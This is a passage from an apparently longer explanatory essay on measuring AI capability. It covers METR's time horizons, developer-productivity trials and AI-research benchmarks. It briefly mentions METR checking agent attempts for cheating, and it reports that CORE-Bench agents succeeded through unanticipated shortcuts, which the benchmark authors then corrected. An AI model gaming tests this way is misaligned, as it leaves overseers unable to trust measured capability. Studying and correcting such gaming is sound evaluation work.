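AI has run out of stronger human opponents in contests, but in principle there is always a longer task to try. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

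### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to around 30 hours.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
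| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

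The models then attempt the tasks as agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure: six attempts per task, a program that marks the results, and human reviewers who check suspicious attempts for cheating. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is 1/2 whatever the value of b. The number b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

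METR's original estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, was a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a summary of METR's results by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures are enough to find b. If p is 0.8 when t is 25, then (25/137)^b must equal 0.25, so b = ln(0.25) / ln(25/137), which is about 0.8. The rest of the curve follows:

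| Human time | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

With b at 0.8, GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers GPT-5's odds of success about as much as adding 100 points to an opponent's Elo rating lowers a player's odds of winning. Because the decline is so gradual, GPT-5 is highly reliable only on very short tasks, and the same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

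METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. One of the original paper's main authors estimates in a later note for METR that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A 50% success rate across tasks of a given length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than a person.

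### From a seven-month doubling to a work week

Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at around 50 minutes. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. Growth might have been faster since 2024, but there were too few models to be sure.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

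| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns mostly cover the same models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which made the slope between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. So the choice of tasks can change the apparent speed of progress as well as the individual horizons. This effect doesn't show in the since-2019 figure because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

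The revised suite was hard enough for only a few months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. When a model fails so few of a test's longest tasks, the test can't show how much longer a task the model could finish.

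METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then Cotra had raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

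That pace is plausible given the earlier figures. Going from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes to 40 hours takes about three and a half doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came a little over a year after GPT-5. But the two figures come from different task suites. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite contains much longer tasks, whose human times are estimates, and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding, so the "work week" figure applies to work with a checkable answer.

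### What happens if the trend continues

A steady doubling time makes extrapolation easy. The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
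|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 39 months |

At the faster pace, starting from November 2026, the horizon would reach one month in mid-2027 and one year in mid-2028. The original paper's extrapolation put the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

An error in today's horizon changes these dates less than an error in the pace does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by a little over four months at the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Using the seven-month doubling time instead delays the one-year horizon by 19 months.

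*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same landmarks and describes the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace software products. Its error bands come from resampling the models thousands of times, so they exclude uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. Following METR's warning, it also drops models with horizons above 16 hours, so the fitted line stops well short of a 40-hour week.

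It is also unclear what a one-year horizon would mean. People rarely do a year's work alone, and according to METR's note, none of the tasks behind the published trend involved repeated exchanges with a person. A model with a one-year horizon might be able to do a year-long project only with regular feedback from a manager, or it might need no feedback, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

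Cotra adds that long projects can usually be split into shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last, but they can share a month-long project and almost have to share one that would take a person years. If every long project could be split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no wider context might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, in which case agents could do a year's worth of work before their measured horizon reached one year.

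### Why a contest hour and an engineering hour differ

Time horizons seem to allow a direct comparison between contests and engineering, because people's work on both can be timed. One could time contestants on each problem, find the solving time at which a model succeeds half the time, and compare it with METR's figure for software.

The relevant length is that of each problem, not the whole contest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. The 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals represented 15 hours of human work, five for each of three students. By METR's rule they were 12 tasks averaging 75 minutes each, so OpenAI's perfect score isn't evidence of a 15-hour horizon. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem,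 and the earlier attempts are needed to make sense of it. The SQLite fault in Django was a small example of this.

A one-hour contest problem may be easier or harder for a model than an hour of engineering. A contestant spends much of the hour looking for an idea. A model trained on thousands of past problems may recognise the idea at once, or find it by writing and testing a thousand programs. An engineer may spend the hour learning how a particular codebase behaves. Training on other codebases helps a model learn this faster, but it still has to read the files and run the code.

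In engineering, the measured length of a task also depends much more on who is timed than it does in contests. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks from METR's own codebase and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched METR's horizons only when task length was based on the contractors' times. At those ratios, a model with a five-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing changes that take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Contest problems have no equivalent gap, because the statement contains everything needed and no contestant has worked on the problem before. An hour of a maintainer's work can therefore count as much longer on METR's scale than an hour on a contest problem, even before accounting for difficulty.

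Horizons also differ between fields. In July 2025, METR applied its method to other benchmarks and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. According to a later METR note, horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. The note also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon measured on contest problems would therefore not be enough to infer the software horizon.

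Even within METR's own suite, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. AI systems therefore needed much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

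Typical contests allow 18 to 36 minutes per problem, so many contest problems fall in or near that flat stretch. Contest problems would need their own curve, which might be flat somewhere else or not at all. Anyone converting contest results into horizons would first need to check where the curve is flat, if anywhere. In some fields, the relationship between human time and AI success is weak throughout. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found human time a poor predictor of AI success on videos and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

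Finally, some contest problems have no human completion time. The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final had two problems that no finalist solved, so there are no successful attempts to average. Someone could estimate how long the finalists would have needed, as METR does for tasks without good human times, but that would be a guess, since the finalists might never have solved them. On contest problems, a time horizon therefore has much the same limit as a rating.

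### How far to trust the numbers

METR's critics and its own staff agree on many of the measure's weaknesses. The most basic is that too few long tasks have measured human completion times. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Because there are so few long tasks, getting a handful right can change a model's horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can make large gains this way through luck or overfitting, meaning training aimed so closely at such tasks that it doesn't help elsewhere. The fitted curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so a surprising result at one length shifts the prediction at every other length. For example, according to METR's note, better results on the longest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model has become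 no worse at short ones.

The confidence intervals reflect some of this. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The January revision raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. The note's author has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

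METR replies that the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a twofold error in some of them hardly changes the slope. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, for tasks that nobody had completed, and for failed human attempts, which METR normally ignores. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

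An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the real growth would be faster than the published trend. The November update relies even more on estimated times, so these doubts apply to the 3.6-month figure at least as much as to the older ones.

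Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI system a single ability number, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. When they rescaled those numbers and plotted them against release dates, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current suite should follow the same line. Horizons could jump with little real improvement if there is another range where longer tasks are barely harder, and they would grow more slowly if difficulty rose steeply with length.

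Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each one is self-contained and well specified, and a program marks the result. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is fair evidence that progress isn't confined to the tidiest work. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because even the messiest tasks were marked automatically. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

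Automatic marking also makes METR's tasks resemble the ones on which companies train their models. METR acknowledges in its note that it is hard to write automatically marked tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because they would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's graph.

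Even an accurate horizon doesn't show how much work an employer can hand over to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR adds in its note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that may take a person longer to fix. To estimate from a horizon how much AI speeds up work, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code themselves.

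## What happens when working developers use AI

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure uplift, which is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. It paid 16 experienced programmers to carry on with their normal work, chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, and recorded their screens. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. That figure applies to the tools of early 2025, and later results are more favourable to AI.

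### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, usually small enough to finish in about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

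The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it banned. They reported how long each took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could seem more productive with AI by splitting one task into two. METR estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and F is the developer's own prediction of the time without AI. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Including F corrects for that difference and lowers the estimate to 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The 19% estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.174, because e^0.174 is about 1.19.

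Almost everybody had expected AI to save time. On average, 34 economists predicted that it would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers predicted 24%, and after the trial they still thought AI had saved them 20%. Although they misjudged AI's effect, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predicted and actual times.

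### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. They also warn that most of this evidence comes from small subsets of the data.

The developers' familiarity with their projects seems to have mattered. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory. It was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. The developers also knew things about the code that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for older data. The size of the projects also caused problems, as the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file.

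The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a task with AI before discarding everything and starting again. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They were free to ignore the AI, so it could keep slowing them down only if they didn't notice. Their overoptimism is therefore the fifth explanation supported by evidence.

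Several possible flaws in the study do not explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Developers used AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned, too few to matter much. The slowdown was about the same whether work time was measured from screen recordings or reported by the developers. Most of their AI tools ran models that were among the best available at the time.

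It is less clear whether more practice would have helped. The one developer with over 50 hours of experience in Cursor appeared to be faster with AI. After publication, a second participant reported more than 100 hours in Cursor, and including that person's tasks reduced the apparent gain to about zero. Some developers said AI made the work less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards, so they may have accepted working somewhat more slowly because it was easier.

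The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer could believe that AI had slowed the work down at the time, but found this much harder to believe of the models released later that year.

### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

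METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
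|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) regards them as probable lower bounds on the true time savings, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to join the trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

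Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total time by 67%, from 56 hours to 18.4. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of 10%.

These numbers are invented, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Other developers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

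METR concluded that recent models probably sped developers up, and began redesigning the experiment instead of firmly estimating the gain. The missing estimate is a serious problem for forecasters because the method became unreliable just as AI became more useful.

### How much faster people feel

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

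AI can increase speed more than it increases value, because it changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built it without AI. Counting the whole week as time saved would exaggerate the benefit.

The respondents may also have misjudged both quantities. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial measured a slowdown at around that time, although it involved different people and a different question. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2% of the people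 METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

Records of AI use avoid some of these problems but have others. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Like the survey, this method can count work that nobody would have done without AI.

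### Studies that count output

Studies of developers' output have found larger benefits from AI than METR's trials. In some of the best-known early trials, Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave a random subset of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

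These trials are dated because they tested autocomplete built on models weaker than GPT-4. They also don't contradict METR's first result, because many of the developers were less experienced and the trials measured a different outcome. A "task" here was a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review, so developers could complete more tasks without doing more work by making smaller pull requests.

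*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers later tools and follows the work further towards the user. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They compared how the two developers' output changed.

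| Measure of output | Estimated level after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

One kind of agent works alongside a developer, and the other works alone on an assigned task. Measured by lines of code alone, AI made developers 17 times as productive, but releases rose by 30%.

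Nobody assigned these tools at random, and developers may adopt AI when they are about to start a busy project, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching people on their activity in the previous 12 weeks, and they checked the method on coding tools that don't use AI. Their estimates may still be too high. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, whereas the company trials found a 14% rise in a similar measure, code updates, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The trials were noisy, so chance could also explain the difference.

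### Why more code need not mean more finished work

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which means not very easily. If code and human effort have equal weight, output is

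Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort that follows. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to 1.26. Further code adds almost nothing unless people put more effort into the later stages or AI takes over some of that work too. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind.

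Data from companies also suggest that review limits output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry over to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Many agent patches that pass a project's tests would still fail a maintainer's review, so someone has to check them for faults before they reach users.

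Finished software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### Contest results and the effect on real work

AI's results in contests and benchmarks improved greatly over the period of these studies. The table shows the general state of AI, because the developers often used systems other than those with the best results.

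| Study | AI in contests at the time | AI on software tasks at the time | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company trials of Copilot | AlphaCode near the middle of the field | Claude 2 solved 2% of SWE-bench tasks | 26% more completed tasks |
| METR's first trial | o3 rated around 2,700 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes | 19% more time per task |
| METR's follow-up | An OpenAI system solved all 12 ICPC problems | Best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 75% to 81% | 4% to 18% less time per task, with wide intervals |

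The measured benefit didn't rise steadily with contest results, so no simple rule converts a rating into a gain in productivity. This doesn't show that contest skill is useless to developers, because the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and measures of success. The closest thing to a fair comparison over time comes from the ten returning developers, who seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it. But their tools had improved in many ways besides contest skill.

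Benchmarks based on real software can also mislead if the reader ignores how well the people who were timed knew the code. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, who can be many times slower than its maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon might therefore correspond to tasks that take a maintainer only about three to ten minutes, while tasks in the first trial averaged two hours. This conversion probably understates the model's ability, since it sometimes passed the tests on much longer tasks. But its patches still needed work before anyone could merge them, and developers who knew their code well had little to gain from unfinished patches.

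High scores still don't guarantee professional-quality work, even from much newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

Researchers can test whether a higher-scoring model helps people more by assigning models at random and keeping everything else the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the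 total uplift from either model. It also used a single task with an exact measure of success, the script's running time.

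## Research tasks with a score and research tasks without one

Of the tasks in AI research, making code faster is the most like a programming contest, and choosing which questions to study is the least like one. Researchers also reproduce published results, run and debug experiments, and interpret what they find.

### RE-Bench

METR built *RE-Bench*, a set of seven tasks, to compare AI with human experts at research engineering (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The tasks include speeding up a fine-tuning script, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, and getting an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve programming contest problems.

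Each task begins with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. METR's strong solution scores 1, and better solutions score higher. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%.

The AI agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-preview. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best of them scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and the agents could divide their time into many short attempts. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which gave them an early lead, but the experts gained more from extra time.

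Models have improved a lot since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates from METR's later runs, which count an attempt as successful if its score passes a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Anthropic released all three within about five months. The rates are rough because there are only seven tasks, and later models may have seen the tasks in training because METR has published them. Still, RE-Bench can no longer separate the best models.

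METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate research.

METR now uses a harder task based on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so well on a restricted version that METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

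### Machine-learning contests and published papers

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. An agent has 24 hours per contest, and the benchmark compares its result with the original human leaderboard. In 2024, the best agent, running o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. In January 2026, *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* reported a rate of 56.4% for a system called ML-Master 2.0. Some of the human results are years old, so the agents' success may come partly from newer methods.

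Kaggle contests are much like heuristic contests, with a clear goal and a score for every attempt. Reproducing a published paper requires more interpretation. In *PaperBench* (2025), also from OpenAI, an agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and must write code to rerun its main experiments without using the authors' code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 tasks into 8,316 small requirements. A language model checks whether each requirement is met, and the benchmark combines the results into a weighted score.

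The best agent in the original study, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. These scores are from early 2025 and almost certainly understate what current models can do.

Reproduction is easier when the original code is available. CORE-Bench asks agents to get a paper's published code running and recover its results, which often means fixing missing or outdated software. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) reports that agents have saturated the benchmark's hardest level, but that some agents' success came from shortcuts nobody had anticipated when weaker agents took the test. Siegel and Narayanan therefore released a corrected version.

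Siegel and Narayanan then ran a small randomised experiment on real reproduction tasks. People with an agent worked about twice as fast as people without one. The true gain was probably larger, because about a fifth of the attempts without AI hit the time limit. In this case, a saturated benchmark did correspond to a measurable benefit for people, on work very close to what the benchmark tests.

### How AlphaEvolve improves code

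AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them, much as AI systems do in heuristic contests. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them in a prompt.
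2. Google's Gemini models suggest changes.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't get stuck on one.

The Gemini models themselves stay the same throughout, and only the program improves.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would typically have spent.

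The two percentages imply the kernel's share of training time. Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its time. If that saving is 1% of the total training time, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%.

Larger gains would require improving many other parts of training or finding a better training method. AlphaEvolve could also search for better methods, but its evaluator would have to train a model to score each one. That is practical for small models, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

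### Running experiments

*RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests whether agents can improve a model by choosing its training data. An agent prepares some data, trains a model on it, looks at the model's benchmark score and tries again. The paper reports 24 main runs, with a median time of 6.55 hours and a median training cost of $62.51. A later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 runs, while in the other ten the agent's further experiments led to no improvement.

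Spending more didn't guarantee success. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent $300 trying to improve a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro and reached only 9%. Later attempts often did worse than earlier ones, so it was important to keep the best version.

*ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents more freedom to choose what to try. Its five research projects, divided into 39 sub-tasks, come from published papers with the researchers' new method removed, so the agent has to find its own. The agent's progress levelled off after about nine hours, but in its one successful run it beat the human solution from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2025. That result was impressive, but a laboratory would need agents that produce such results regularly.

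Agents must also judge whether an improvement will hold up beyond their own tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026) has 26 long engineering tasks. Agents test their work on development cases, and the benchmark then scores it under hidden conditions. The development results helped identify the better solutions but substantially overstated their scores under the hidden conditions. Researchers face the same problem when they choose the best of many experiments, because the best result often owes something to luck.

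### From olympiad gold to famous open problems

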